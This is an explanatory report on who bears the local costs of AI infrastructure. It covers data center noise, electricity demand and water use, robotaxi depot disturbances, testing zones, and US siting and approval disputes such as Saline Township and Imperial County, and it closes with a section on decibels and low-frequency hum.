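# Who Bears the Local Costs of AI Infrastructure: Data Centers, Robotaxi Depots and Testing Zones

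## The facilities and the costs they place on neighbors

The local costs of AI infrastructure are the burdens people bear because of where they live relative to the equipment behind an AI service. They include noise, exhaust, traffic, pressure on water supplies and, over a wider area, higher electricity bills. A chatbot user may be a thousand miles from the data center that processes the request, and a robotaxi passenger rarely sees the depot where the car is parked overnight, but other people live next to these sites. Most of the evidence on how these neighbors fare comes from the United States. Findings from Virginia or California may not hold in Ireland or Japan, because rules on zoning, utilities and pollution differ between countries.

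The equipment sits in data centers, in depots where robotaxi companies keep their cars, and in the streets or airspace where companies test autonomous vehicles and drones.

### Data centers

*Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines a data center as a facility that houses and runs large computer systems. It contains servers, storage devices and network equipment. When considering the effect on neighbors, it is more useful to think of the building as a large user of electricity and a source of heat.

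Electricity arrives on high-voltage lines and enters a substation, a fenced yard where transformers lower the voltage. A substation alone can take up a lot of land. The utility Dominion Energy proposed a five-acre substation and transmission lines 120 feet tall to serve data centers in Fairfax County, Virginia, the local news site FFXnow reported. From the substation, cables carry power to the racks of computers, and batteries cover brief interruptions. The chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat to chillers, cooling towers or banks of fans on the roof or along the walls, and this equipment releases it outdoors. Cooling towers do this partly by evaporating water.

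Neighbors mostly notice a data center's power and cooling equipment. Transformers hum, cooling fans run day and night, and backup generators, usually diesel, run during power cuts and regular tests. The tests sometimes use load banks, devices that draw power so that a generator can run at full strength without the computers. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) distinguishes the continuous noise of cooling from the intermittent noise of generator tests, and adds that a site's total noise is the sum of many machines. Some developers also install turbines or engines on site to power the data center directly, as in Southaven, Mississippi, so neighbors there live next to a power station as well.

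Carlos Yanes lives about 600 feet from an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia. In The Washington Post's *As data centers expand in Northern Virginia, some are noisy neighbors* (2024), he said that at night he hears revving machinery and then whirring exhaust fans, and that the noise has largely driven his family out of the upper floor. This is one household's account, but the equipment is not unusual.

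Most older data centers draw one or two megawatts or less, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, while new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The campus serves the AI company Anthropic, and its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the whole city of San Diego. At full load, those computers would give off as much heat as roughly 700,000 household space heaters. With cooling included, the campus would peak at about 1,240 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's default ratio of total power to computing power for Amazon, 1.2. Epoch AI's power figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is likely to be off by a factor of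 more than 1.4. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a running database.

Campuses like that are still the exception. A Harvard-led team found 403 hyperscale data centers in the United States, campus-scale sites that serve major computing companies, and estimated that they used a total of about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025. That was 1.8 percent of national consumption, according to Edwards (2026) in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*. The average site drew about 23 megawatts. The load is unevenly distributed, and in at least four states hyperscale sites use 10 percent or more of all electricity sold, as Aldern (2026) reports in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*.

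*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers of every size used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. The team, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bases its estimates on shipments of computer equipment. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 521 to 843. Under that forecast, data centers would account for a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030.

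Forecasts in gigawatts need more care because they usually describe capacity, the most a site could draw, rather than what it uses. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half the grid capacity they request, partly because operators want spare equipment in case something fails. Their figure of 649 terawatt-hours a year equals an average draw of 74 gigawatts, which implies about 148 gigawatts of grid connections. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research firm BloombergNEF expects 194 gigawatts by 2035, 83 percent more than it forecast seven months earlier. Such a large revision in so short a time makes the forecast a weak basis for planning a power line that will stand for forty years.

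The United States had more than 3,000 working data centers in February 2026 and more than 1,500 in development, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*. Of the planned data centers, 39 percent are in counties that have none today, where officials and residents have not dealt with one before.

### Robotaxi depots

A robotaxi depot is a lot or garage where driverless taxis charge, park and wait between trips while workers clean and repair them. Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off* describes a depot belonging to Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest US robotaxi service. It sits behind barbed wire between a freeway overpass and some warehouses, and has a row of 19 charging stations that serve two cars each. About 70 people staff each depot, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are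 Just Part Of The Nightmare*, and they come and go at shift changes.

On an ordinary night, a robotaxi might drive empty across town to its depot around eleven, when few people want rides and its battery is low. Other cars have arrived at the same time, so it waits at the entrance with its lights on. When a bay comes free, the car reverses in, beeping. A worker plugs it in, the charger's electronics and cooling fans start up, and somebody vacuums the seats. When the battery is full, the car pulls out to make room, and another backs into the bay, also beeping. The first car leaves the depot before the morning rush, empty again, by the same streets.

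Robotaxi depots disturb neighbors because their noise repeats while people are asleep, even though it is quiet by factory standards. *Waymo Has A Charging Problem* (George, 2025) describes two lots in Santa Monica, California, where as many as 56 cars reportedly charged and neighbors complained of beeping, charger noise, cleaning, traffic and flashing lights. If each of the 56 cars came in only once between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., one would back into a bay every seven or eight minutes on average.

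Building depots far from any house would avoid most of these problems, but it would add deadhead miles, the distance a taxi covers without a passenger, which earn nothing and drain the battery. George points out that this pulls depots toward the districts where riders live. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Of those miles, 47.9 percent, or about 16 million, had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. They include trips to and from depots, trips to collect passengers and driving between rides, and the state's data do not separate these.

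Robotaxi fleets are growing so quickly that the depots' neighbors have had little time to get used to them. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* first reported (Dimauro, 2026). It was serving 15 cities in eight states by September and averages more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The cars, which all need somewhere to charge, are concentrated in certain cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg tally of more than 1,200 around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and about 100 in Dallas.

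### Testing zones

A testing zone is an area of public streets or airspace where a government lets a company try out autonomous vehicles or drones, so residents live inside the site rather than next to it. A test car may pass the same homes many times a day, and a drone on a trial delivery flies over the gardens of people who ordered nothing. Because the company puts up no building on the street, the tests don't trigger the zoning procedure that a building would, and there is no property line where an inspector could measure the noise.

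There is also no sharp line between testing and ordinary service. Stumpf notes that Waymo is testing its cars in London and Tokyo, while in its existing US markets it simply expands its service area. It added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within one week of October 2026, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). In California, the company's latest filing for its driverless service lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. At the usual 4,000 or so residents per tract, those tracts have about 25 million residents. Hubbard cautions that the list shows where Waymo may operate, and that nobody outside the company can tell from it where the cars actually went.

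### Why the costs concentrate

People can use an AI service from far away, but only those who live near the data center hear its noise. This is largely why a few people can bear a heavy cost for something that benefits millions slightly.

Suppose a data center serves 10 million people, each of whom would pay $2 a year to keep what it provides. The benefit is $20 million a year. Suppose also that 500 households live within earshot, and each would need $3,000 a year to be no worse off than before. Their loss is $1.5 million a year, less than a thirteenth of the benefit. If each user paid fifteen cents a year, the households would be fully compensated and every user would still be $1.85 ahead. But no market collects that money, because the noise reaches the households without anyone buying or selling it. Unless a law, a permit condition or a negotiated agreement provides for compensation, the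 households bear the whole loss.

The example also predicts who will attend a hearing, since someone who stands to lose $3,000 has reason to spend several evenings in a council chamber, while a gain of $2 is too small to prompt even an email. The neighbors still face organized opponents, because some of the benefit is concentrated too, in the developer's profit, the landowner's sale price and the county's tax receipts.

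If the same project also raises electricity bills by 50 cents a month for 2 million customers of the local utility, the added cost is $12 million a year. That is eight times what the neighbors lose, but hardly anyone notices it. At a dollar a month, the added cost is $24 million, and the project's total costs exceed its benefits. The 500 households would still be the angriest because each of them loses far more, so how loudly people complain is a poor guide to the total loss.

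### How far each cost reaches

The costs of these facilities spread over different distances. Noise, light and traffic stay within a few streets of the site or along the roads that lead to it, although low-pitched sound carries farther than high. Air pollution and water use affect a region, because exhaust drifts over town lines and everyone who draws on the same river or aquifer shares the supply. Electricity bills are affected across a utility's whole territory, because customers share the cost of power plants and lines. A household a hundred miles from the nearest data center can therefore pay part of the cost of supplying it with power.

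Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, studied them in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). The report found more serious problems near the sites than across the region. It called data centers "largely incompatible with residential use," as quoted by NBC Washington, and found that more of them were going up near homes. Regionally, it found that backup generators pollute but seldom run, that existing rules largely curb the damage, and that water use was sustainable at the time. Data centers were paying the full cost of their service, but their growth would probably raise other customers' bills. The increase could reach $37 a month by 2040, NBC Washington reported. The finding of limited regional harm deserves the most caution now, because it concerned generators that stand idle nearly all year, while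 a turbine that serves as a site's main power supply runs for most of it.

How far each cost reaches also matters when reading statistics about who lives "near" a data center. Pew Research Center calculates that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. That radius is sensible for exhaust but far too wide for fan noise, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people the noise keeps awake. The host community, in the narrower sense of people close enough to hear a site, breathe its emissions or share its water and roads, varies in size with the cost being measured. Depots and testing zones mostly impose neighborhood-level costs.

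### Two kinds of fairness

People who call a data center or depot unfair may mean that the burden falls on a particular street, or on people who were already poorer or sicker than average, while the benefits go elsewhere. Philosophers call this a question of distributive fairness. Or they may be objecting to how the decision was made, which is a question of procedural fairness. This depends on whether the people affected knew of the plan in time, had accurate information and had a real chance to change the result.

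A fair distribution of costs and a fair procedure can easily occur without each other. If the developer paid each of the 500 households $3,000 a year, but officials agreed to the project in private and announced it once construction had begun, nobody would lose money, but the residents would still have a grievance that the payments did not address. If the town instead held a year of open hearings with full disclosure and then a town-wide vote, 20,000 residents could outvote the 500 households and offer them nothing. The procedure would be hard to fault, but the 500 households would bear the whole loss.

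Complaints about who bears the costs can be checked against sound readings, utility bills and census data, and remedied with payments or quieter equipment. Complaints about how a project was approved depend on notices, contracts and meeting minutes, and the remedy has to come before the vote. Both are harder to resolve when the costs cross local boundaries. A town council answers to its own voters, including those who live within earshot, but the exhaust and the bills may fall on people in the next county who had no vote on the project.

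## How a data center site is chosen and approved

By the time residents hear of a proposed data center, the developer has usually chosen the land and asked the utility for power. The public decisions come late, and each official body rules on only part of the project. A township board decides only how land may be used, while the state regulator that reviews the power contract may have no authority over the site. In the United States, the steps usually run in the order below, though some overlap.

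| Step | Who decides | What the public can see | Where residents can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a site | The developer | Very little | Earlier, when the local government writes its zoning rules |
| Option on the land | The developer and the landowner | Very little, unless they record the option | Nowhere |
| Confidentiality agreement | The developer and the officials who sign | Sometimes the agreement itself, through a records request | At public meetings, if they learn of it |
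| Request for power | The utility, and sometimes a state regulator | Regulatory filings, often with parts blacked out | Written comments, hearings and appeals |
| Zoning | An elected board for a rezoning; planning staff for by-right approval | Notices and agendas for a rezoning; permit records for by-right approval | Hearings, lawsuits and, in some places, a referendum |
| Environmental permits | Mostly state or regional agencies | Applications and draft permits | Comment periods, hearings and appeals |
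| Construction | Building inspectors | Permits and the site itself | Complaints and lawsuits |

### What developers look for

Developers usually consider grid capacity first. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, surveys industry guides and earlier research and ranks power first, closely followed by fiber-optic connections. A large AI site may need several hundred megawatts within a few years, so a nearby high-voltage line is not enough if it lacks spare capacity. Developers also compare land prices, flood and earthquake risk, climate, water, tax breaks and how quickly local officials issue permits. Ma writes that water has become more important, but that access to power frequently outweighs it. Long waits for a grid connection are pushing US developers toward what Columbia Business School (2026) calls "power first" siting, sometimes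 with on-site generation.

Distance to users limits the choice of site less than it once did. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so moving a data center 1,000 kilometers farther away adds about 10 milliseconds to each round trip. That may be too long for a trading firm, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to answer won't notice it, and no user is waiting while a company trains a model. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) shows the result on a world map, where AI data centers form clusters while older data centers are scattered near their users. A language model identified the AI sites, so some may be misclassified.

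Data centers that rent space to other companies still locate near their customers. Research by Tommy Pan Fang, described in a guest column for EnergyCapitalHTX, found at least one in every US metropolitan area of more than 700,000 people but none in many mid-sized cities.

### What predicts location

*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo and colleagues, 2026) tests which local characteristics are associated with a larger number of data centers. It compares 910 US "cities" (metropolitan areas and smaller micropolitan ones), then repeats the analysis for 2,137 counties. It uses negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are zero in most places and very high in a few. It puts every characteristic on the same scale, so the strengths of the associations are comparable. The table converts the paper's coefficients into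 multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that a place one standard deviation above average on that characteristic has twice as many data centers as an average place that is otherwise alike.

| Characteristic | Cities | Counties |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generating capacity | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Employment in information technology | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Broadband quality | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Retired coal plants | 1.2 | 1.1 |
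| State tax incentives | 1.1 | No clear link |
| Natural hazards | 0.6 | No clear link |
| Stress on the grid | No clear link | 0.6 |
| Water stress | No clear link | No clear link |

Power, technology jobs and broadband are linked to where data centers are built in both versions of the analysis. Water stress is not linked to location in either version, so there is no sign that developers have avoided dry places. The link with tax incentives is weak and disappears in the county analysis. Incentives may still help a state compete with its neighbors, but these results give little support to the idea that they decide where a developer builds.

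The coal finding is less secure than the paper's title implies. The proposed mechanism is sensible, because a closed plant leaves behind power lines and a grid connection that a data center can use. But the main model fixes in advance how much the counts can vary around their predicted values. When the team estimated that spread from the data, the model fitted better, and neither retired coal plants nor tax incentives had a statistically significant effect. The link with coal still held among cities that already had a data center.

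Planned projects offer some further support. Of 1,221 data centers under development, 6.5 percent are in areas that a 2022 federal policy designates as hurt by coal closures, compared with 3.0 percent of those already operating. In its announcement, NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Inside the Urban Machine* claims on this basis that planned data centers are twice as likely to be in cities overlapping "energy communities," the policy's wider category, as in other cities. The counts show only that the share in coal-closure areas has doubled from a low base. Of the planned sites, 69 percent are outside energy communities of any kind.

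NYU Tandon also reports that 97.5 percent of the 4,283 data centers in the study are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas, and concludes that "the cloud lives downtown." Pew Research Center found that most new data centers are coming to rural areas. The two findings seem to conflict partly because Pew was describing new projects, and partly because metropolitan areas consist of whole counties, so farmland in an outlying township counts as urban. The 97.5 percent figure also gives a small server building in an office district the same weight as a gigawatt campus.

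A snapshot of where power plants and data centers stand cannot show which came first. Ma tests the reverse relationship, whether new power plants follow data centers, using records for 3,005 counties from 2010 to 2024. One model predicts a county's data center floor area and another predicts its newly added generating capacity. Both use income, economic output and population density, and account for differences between counties and between years. Ma then checks whether counties with more floor area than predicted also added more capacity than predicted.

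Ma's study links a 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area to a small increase in new generating capacity, about 3.0 megawatts (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or 2.0 megawatts after limiting extreme values. The effect was strong in the West, absent in the Midwest and South, and negative in the Northeast. Ma also finds a jump three years after a county's first data center, about the time it takes to build a power plant. But the confidence interval for that year runs from −282 to 3,522 megawatts, so the three-year lag remains speculative. The study does not support Ma's conclusion that abundant power is not the main draw for developers, because it measures capacity added each year and does not test whether existing plants and lines attract them.

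### Before the first hearing

Once a site looks promising, the developer usually signs an option with the landowner, paying a fee for the right to buy at an agreed price within a set period. If the project fails, the developer loses only the fee. This lets a developer hold options on several sites at once and drop those where electricity or political support is hard to get. Neighbors rarely hear about an option, and they have no right to object to a private contract.

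Local officials may learn of the project around this time, sometimes after signing an agreement not to reveal details such as the company's name, the location or the expected power demand. In return, they get the information early enough to discuss roads, pipes and taxes. Secrecy helps the developer while it is still assembling land, because owners will ask for more if they know that a rich company wants their field. That reason weakens once the owners have signed contracts. If the secrecy lasts until the rezoning application, officials may have had a year to consider the project, while neighbors get a few weeks. Public-records laws can require agencies to release some of the material but generally let them withhold trade secrets.

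A developer can also decline to name the tenant. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* describes a project in Saline Township, Michigan, whose developer, Related Digital, would say only that its client was a large, publicly traded American technology company. The township refused the project, was sued and settled before the companies announced on October 30, 2025, that the data center was for Oracle and OpenAI.

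Meanwhile, the developer asks the utility for power. Engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the load and what new equipment it would need, and the developer pays deposits to keep its place in the queue. In Saline Township, the nonrefundable deposit to the utility, DTE Energy, was $40 million, according to a lawyer for the landowners and developers cited by Planet Detroit. Residents rarely see this stage unless the utility needs a regulator to approve a special contract.

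DTE did need consent from the state regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, because it was offering special terms for a load of 1,383 megawatts. The commission approved the contracts on December 18, 2025, with conditions meant to protect other customers. It says it can rule on rates and terms of service but has no authority over where a data center goes or how much water it uses (*MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center*, 2025). It held a public hearing on December 3 and took written comments, which numbered more than 5,500 according to the state attorney general's statement, *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application* (2025). It refused requests for a contested case, in which outside parties can examine evidence and question witnesses.

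The commission justified the shorter procedure by saying that Michigan law allows it when a contract will not raise other customers' costs. Opponents reply that a contested case was the way to find out whether this contract would. Earthjustice's *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval* notes that the decision took 48 days, against roughly ten months for most major cases, and relied on confidential contracts and financial analyses. This is one side's account, since Earthjustice represents some of the groups asking the Michigan Court of Appeals to reverse the approval. The objection is still serious, because the commission avoided a contested case by accepting that other customers' costs would not rise, which was the most disputed fact in the case.

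### Rezoning and by-right approval

Most residents first get a formal say during zoning. If the land is not zoned for a data center, the developer needs a rezoning, which an elected board votes on after public notice and a hearing. The board can usually refuse if the project does not fit the community's plan. Some local governments allow data centers in a zone only with a conditional use permit, which lets them set limits on noise and other effects.

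By-right approval gives residents much less influence. Planning staff compare the drawings with written rules, such as those on height and setbacks, and must issue the permit if the project complies. There may be no hearing, and opposition at one would not change the rules. Residents had their main chance to influence those rules when the local government wrote the zoning code, perhaps when a typical data center drew only a megawatt or two.

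A rezoning dispute can end without a vote if the developer withdraws. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer of a 250-megawatt campus withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications after months of protest, citing changes to the zoning ordinance (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*).

A vote does not necessarily settle a dispute over a data center. In August 2026, supervisors in Upper Merion Township, Pennsylvania, unanimously rejected a campus of nearly 5 million square feet, but the developer can appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Pennsylvania also has "deemed approval," under which an application can succeed because officials missed a legal deadline. Landowners in Muncy Township are contesting a deemed approval for a 100-acre data center project, and a judge has let their appeal proceed (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data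 center’s ‘deemed approval’ can move*, 2026). In Sangamon County, Illinois, opponents sought court review of the county board's zoning approval for a hyperscale site, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2026 (Raju, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*, 2026).

### Environmental permits and construction

Environmental permits cover specific effects, such as exhaust or damage to wetlands. An agency can limit emissions or make a developer replace a wetland, but it does not consider whether the town wants the project. Some laws also require a broad environmental study before an agency decides, but many data centers fall below the threshold. In Texas, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025), data center construction rarely triggers a full environmental impact statement. A typical construction permit there does not require the developer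 to model how pollution will spread or add to emissions from nearby sources. Elsewhere, some operators have run gas turbines under an exemption for temporary equipment.

Developers sometimes start work before they have every permit. In July 2026, the Saline Township data center was under construction while a new permit request involving the Saline River was pending (Braddock, 2026, *Saline River at center of permit request*). Local officials can still intervene at this stage. Wayne County, also in Michigan, halted work at a Google site, according to *Data center news* (Blitchok, 2026). But by then the developer has spent a great deal, and its lawyers can cite that spending as a reason to let the project finish.

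### Saline Township: a refusal and a settlement

Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, has about 2,300 residents and several family farms. On September 10, 2025, its elected board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for industrial use. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the township treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that fire and emergency services were not ready for it. The board refused only the rezoning, and it had no power over the electricity contract or the wetland permit.

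Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, alleging exclusionary zoning. Early laws against exclusionary zoning targeted towns that used zoning to keep out poorer people and minorities. In Michigan, the term also covers communities that unreasonably exclude a legitimate land use. Saline Township's code had an industrial category, but no land was zoned for it and the township's plans identified none for the future. The developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing," Inside Climate News reported.

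The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win, and the landowners were preparing to add a claim for damages. One resident said the lawyers had frightened the board by mentioning a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, said such an outcome was "rare, but it's not impossible." A $50 million judgment would be about $22,000 per Saline Township resident, so even a small chance of losing was a serious risk for the farming township.

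On October 1, after meeting privately for two hours, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with Supervisor James Marion opposed. Lucas said the vote did not endorse the data center and described the choice as "do we want it or what could happen to us," according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025).

A judge entered the agreement on October 15 as a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. It allows a data center on 250 of the 575 acres, sets a noise limit of 55 decibels and rules out water for cooling. Related Digital also agreed to pay $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. No court ever found the board's refusal unlawful. The board agreed to settle three weeks after that refusal, under threat of a judgment it could not afford.

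On January 14, 2026, the board changed the site's zoning to industrial, "as ordered by" the court. Two weeks later it voted 5–0 to change the zoning back to agricultural (The Sun Times News, 2026). The developer could still build the data center because its right to do so came from the consent judgment. But the reversal left opponents, who had hoped to force a referendum on the rezoning, with nothing to put on the ballot (ClickOnDetroit, *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum*, 2026). David Landry, the township's attorney at the second meeting, said the January 14 vote had needed correcting because a court cannot order a municipality to zone land in a particular way.

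Kathryn Haushalter, a neighbor, asked to join the original lawsuit before the board restored the agricultural zoning. The judge later denied her request as too late because the case had closed months earlier. The lawyer for the landowners and developers told the court that they had relied on the judgment when they ordered $2 billion of specialized equipment. The project was under construction by the time Haushalter asked the court to reconsider, according to *Saline Twp. Resident Appeals Denial Of Her Suit To Intervene* (Sheldon, 2026).

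Residents had influence for about three weeks, between the board's refusal and its vote to settle, and most of the argument then was between lawyers. Blitchok reported that in November 2026 an Oracle co-chief executive said the technology industry had mishandled its dealings with communities over data centers. Better meetings might have reduced the mistrust, but they would not have fixed the township's lack of industrial land, which was its weak point in court. Lucas thought other communities might have more room to resist. A township that sets aside a suitable industrial site before anyone applies is in a stronger position to refuse an unsuitable one.

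### Imperial County: what a lot merger could decide

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a data center complex of almost a million square feet on about 75 acres in Imperial County, in the desert of southeastern California. The site borders two neighborhoods in the city of Imperial, but the city council has no vote on the project because the land is under the county's jurisdiction. The developer did not need a rezoning. In *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision*, its lawyers cite a judge's tentative finding that data centers are a permitted use in the county's M-1 and M-2 industrial zones and need no conditional use permit.

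California's main environmental review law, the California Environmental Quality Act, applies when officials have discretion over a project. It exempts ministerial decisions, in which officials only check an application against fixed rules. In a November 2025 notice, Imperial County Planning & Development Services (2025) classified a data center project's grading permit as ministerial, so the earthworks needed no environmental study. The City of Imperial sued. It said in its petition that it did not oppose responsible data centers but objected to a "serial ministerial approval process" in which nobody would ever examine the project as a whole.

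The developer asked Imperial County to merge the site's five parcels and a road into one lot. Residents came to speak about the data center when the county planning commission heard the request on December 18, 2025. The commission could decide whether to merge the parcels, but it could not change the zoning, ration the project's water or approve its power supply. The county stressed afterward that the hearing concerned only the merger. A refusal would still have mattered because it would have left lot lines and a road running through the planned complex, but the developer could presumably have redrawn the buildings or applied again.

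The commission neither approved nor denied the merger. It has ten seats, and a motion needs six votes to pass, regardless of attendance. A motion to approve the merger failed with five votes for and two against, and the members then voted 7–0 to postpone the matter, according to a briefing for the county supervisors by Imperial County Planning & Development Services (2026). Nobody moved to deny the merger. The developer and the city appealed to the supervisors. The city also asked a judge to stop the supervisors from voting, arguing that the commission had never made a final decision, KPBS (2026) reported.

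On April 7, 2026, the supervisors approved the merger 4–1. County planners called the merger the only step at which the county had discretion over whether the project went ahead, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026). But Imperial County Planning & Development Services (2026) posted a notice the next day that classed the merger as ministerial too, and therefore exempt from environmental review.

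Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the supervisors could refuse approval because of noise or water, the law required an environmental study first. Otherwise, the testimony on those subjects could not properly have affected their vote. The county could answer that it had discretion only over matters such as property lines and ownership. The legal test supports that distinction, because it depends on whether the county had "authority to shape the project in response to environmental concerns." But in that case, the supervisors could not use the hearing to decide the issues residents had come to discuss.

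Opponents have challenged the merger and the road closure in another lawsuit, *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint for Injunctive Relief*. In June 2026 the supervisors imposed a temporary moratorium on data centers, but Imperial County acknowledged that a court later ordered it to set the moratorium aside. When the supervisors approved the merger, the developer still needed electricity from the local public utility. An elected board governs the utility, and KPBS reported that the developer's spokesman was running for a seat on the board.

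### State and federal power over local decisions

A state can take a decision away from local governments, which lawyers call preemption. Michigan did this for renewable energy with a 2023 law that lets its Public Service Commission approve large wind, solar and battery projects over local objections. An appeals court upheld most of the commission's rules in May 2026 but found that some limited local power too much, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court Delivers Split Ruling on Michigan’s Renewable Energy Regulations* (2026). Leach's *State high court ruling reshapes solar battle as Zeeland Twp. lawsuit returns* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court has since affirmed the commission's authority, which affects a disputed 200-megawatt solar project in Ottawa County.

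The same commission has no such power over data centers. In principle, a Michigan township is therefore freer to refuse a data center than a solar farm that might help supply it. In Saline Township, though, the threat of damages had much the same effect as a state override. Residents did slightly better than they would have under an override, because the township could expect $14 million and a noise limit in exchange for its consent.

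The federal government has so far intervened mainly through its permits and land. In an executive order of July 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to speed up their reviews of large data center projects, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and to make suitable federal sites available. The order can shorten the wait for a developer who needs a federal wetland permit, but because it is directed at federal agencies, it cannot by itself cancel a county's zoning code. It would have done little in Saline Township, where the obstacle was a local zoning vote, or in Imperial County, where the dispute concerns state environmental law.

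### China's national siting plan

In China, site selection starts with a national plan. Under the Eastern Data, Western Computing program, the government steers data center clusters inland, away from crowded eastern cities. Columbia Business School credits this with faster construction and less strain on city grids, and suggests it as a possible template for Western countries.

A national planner can compare possible sites, which no local board in the United States can do. Saline Township's trustees could approve or reject one set of fields, but they could not consider whether a site twenty miles away would disturb fewer people, and no other public body was responsible for doing so. Speed and relief for the grid benefit the whole system, but they don't show that people beside an inland cluster are better off than the people of Saline Township, who could at least use the power to refuse as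 leverage in bargaining.

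## Noise from data centers

The Saline Township settlement limits the data center's noise to 55 decibels. Whether neighbors can sleep under such a limit also depends on the noise's pitch, because a low hum and a high hiss can give the same reading outdoors but sound very different in a bedroom.

### Fans, transformers and turbines

Cooling fans are usually the main source of continuous noise. Each time a blade passes a fixed part, it sends out a pulse of pressure, and people hear a rapid series of pulses as a tone. The tone's frequency in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, depends on the number of blades and the fan's speed in revolutions per minute (rpm):

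frequency = blades × rpm / 60

Residents near Williston, North Dakota, took sound readings of an Atlas Power data center, but the operator dismissed the readings as uncalibrated. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) reports that acoustic consultants found a strong 118 Hz tone in broadcast audio of the site and inferred that it had six-blade fans turning at about 1,180 rpm. A fan with six blades at that speed produces a hum at 6 × 1,180 / 60 = 118 Hz, a little more than an octave below middle C. A recording like that can reveal the pitch of a sound but not how loud it was at anyone's house.

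Transformers hum because alternating current magnetizes their steel cores twice per cycle, and the steel changes length very slightly each time. On North America's 60 Hz grid, this produces a tone at 120 Hz, with others at 240 and 360 Hz. Where data centers generate power on site, gas turbines add a whine and a continuous low rumble. AI data centers run near full load at all hours, so there is little reason to slow the fans at night.

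### Adding up decibels

The decibel scale is logarithmic. Each increase of 10 dB means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Adding a second identical machine beside the first doubles the sound energy, which raises the level by about 3 dB (10 × log₁₀(2)). Two 50 dB fans therefore produce about 53 dB together.

Sound from a small source spreads over a growing sphere. At twice the distance, it covers four times the area, so the level falls by about 6 dB (10 × log₁₀(1/4) ≈ −6). A machine that measures 55 dB at 600 feet would measure about 49 dB at 1,200 feet. The level falls more slowly near the edge of a campus hundreds of feet wide, because the campus is a large source.

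In a briefing for its supervisors, Prince William County, Virginia (2025), gave an example in which three new data centers raise a neighborhood's noise from 40 to 49 decibels, adding 3 dB each. Each 3 dB increase requires the new building to be as loud as everything already there combined. That could happen if officials remeasured the background noise before each approval and allowed the new building to match it. If each building instead produced 40 dB, the total would be 46 dB.

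### Why low pitches reach the bedroom

A sound wave at 118 Hz is about nine and a half feet long, while one at 1,000 Hz is a little over a foot. Waves bend around obstacles that are not much larger than their wavelength, so a wall or an earth bank blocks hiss much better than hum. Air also absorbs high pitches more than low ones. Over a kilometer, mild and fairly humid air reduces a 4,000 Hz sound by about 33 dB but a 125 Hz sound by less than half a decibel.

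Houses also block low-pitched sound less than high-pitched sound. Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), a memo by the county's acoustic consultant, gives typical reductions of 25 dB at 1,000 Hz, 19 dB at 125 Hz and 11 dB at 31.5 Hz for a wood-frame house with its windows open about two inches. Reflections between the walls can make a low tone louder in some parts of a room.

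### How a site can meet its limit and still hum

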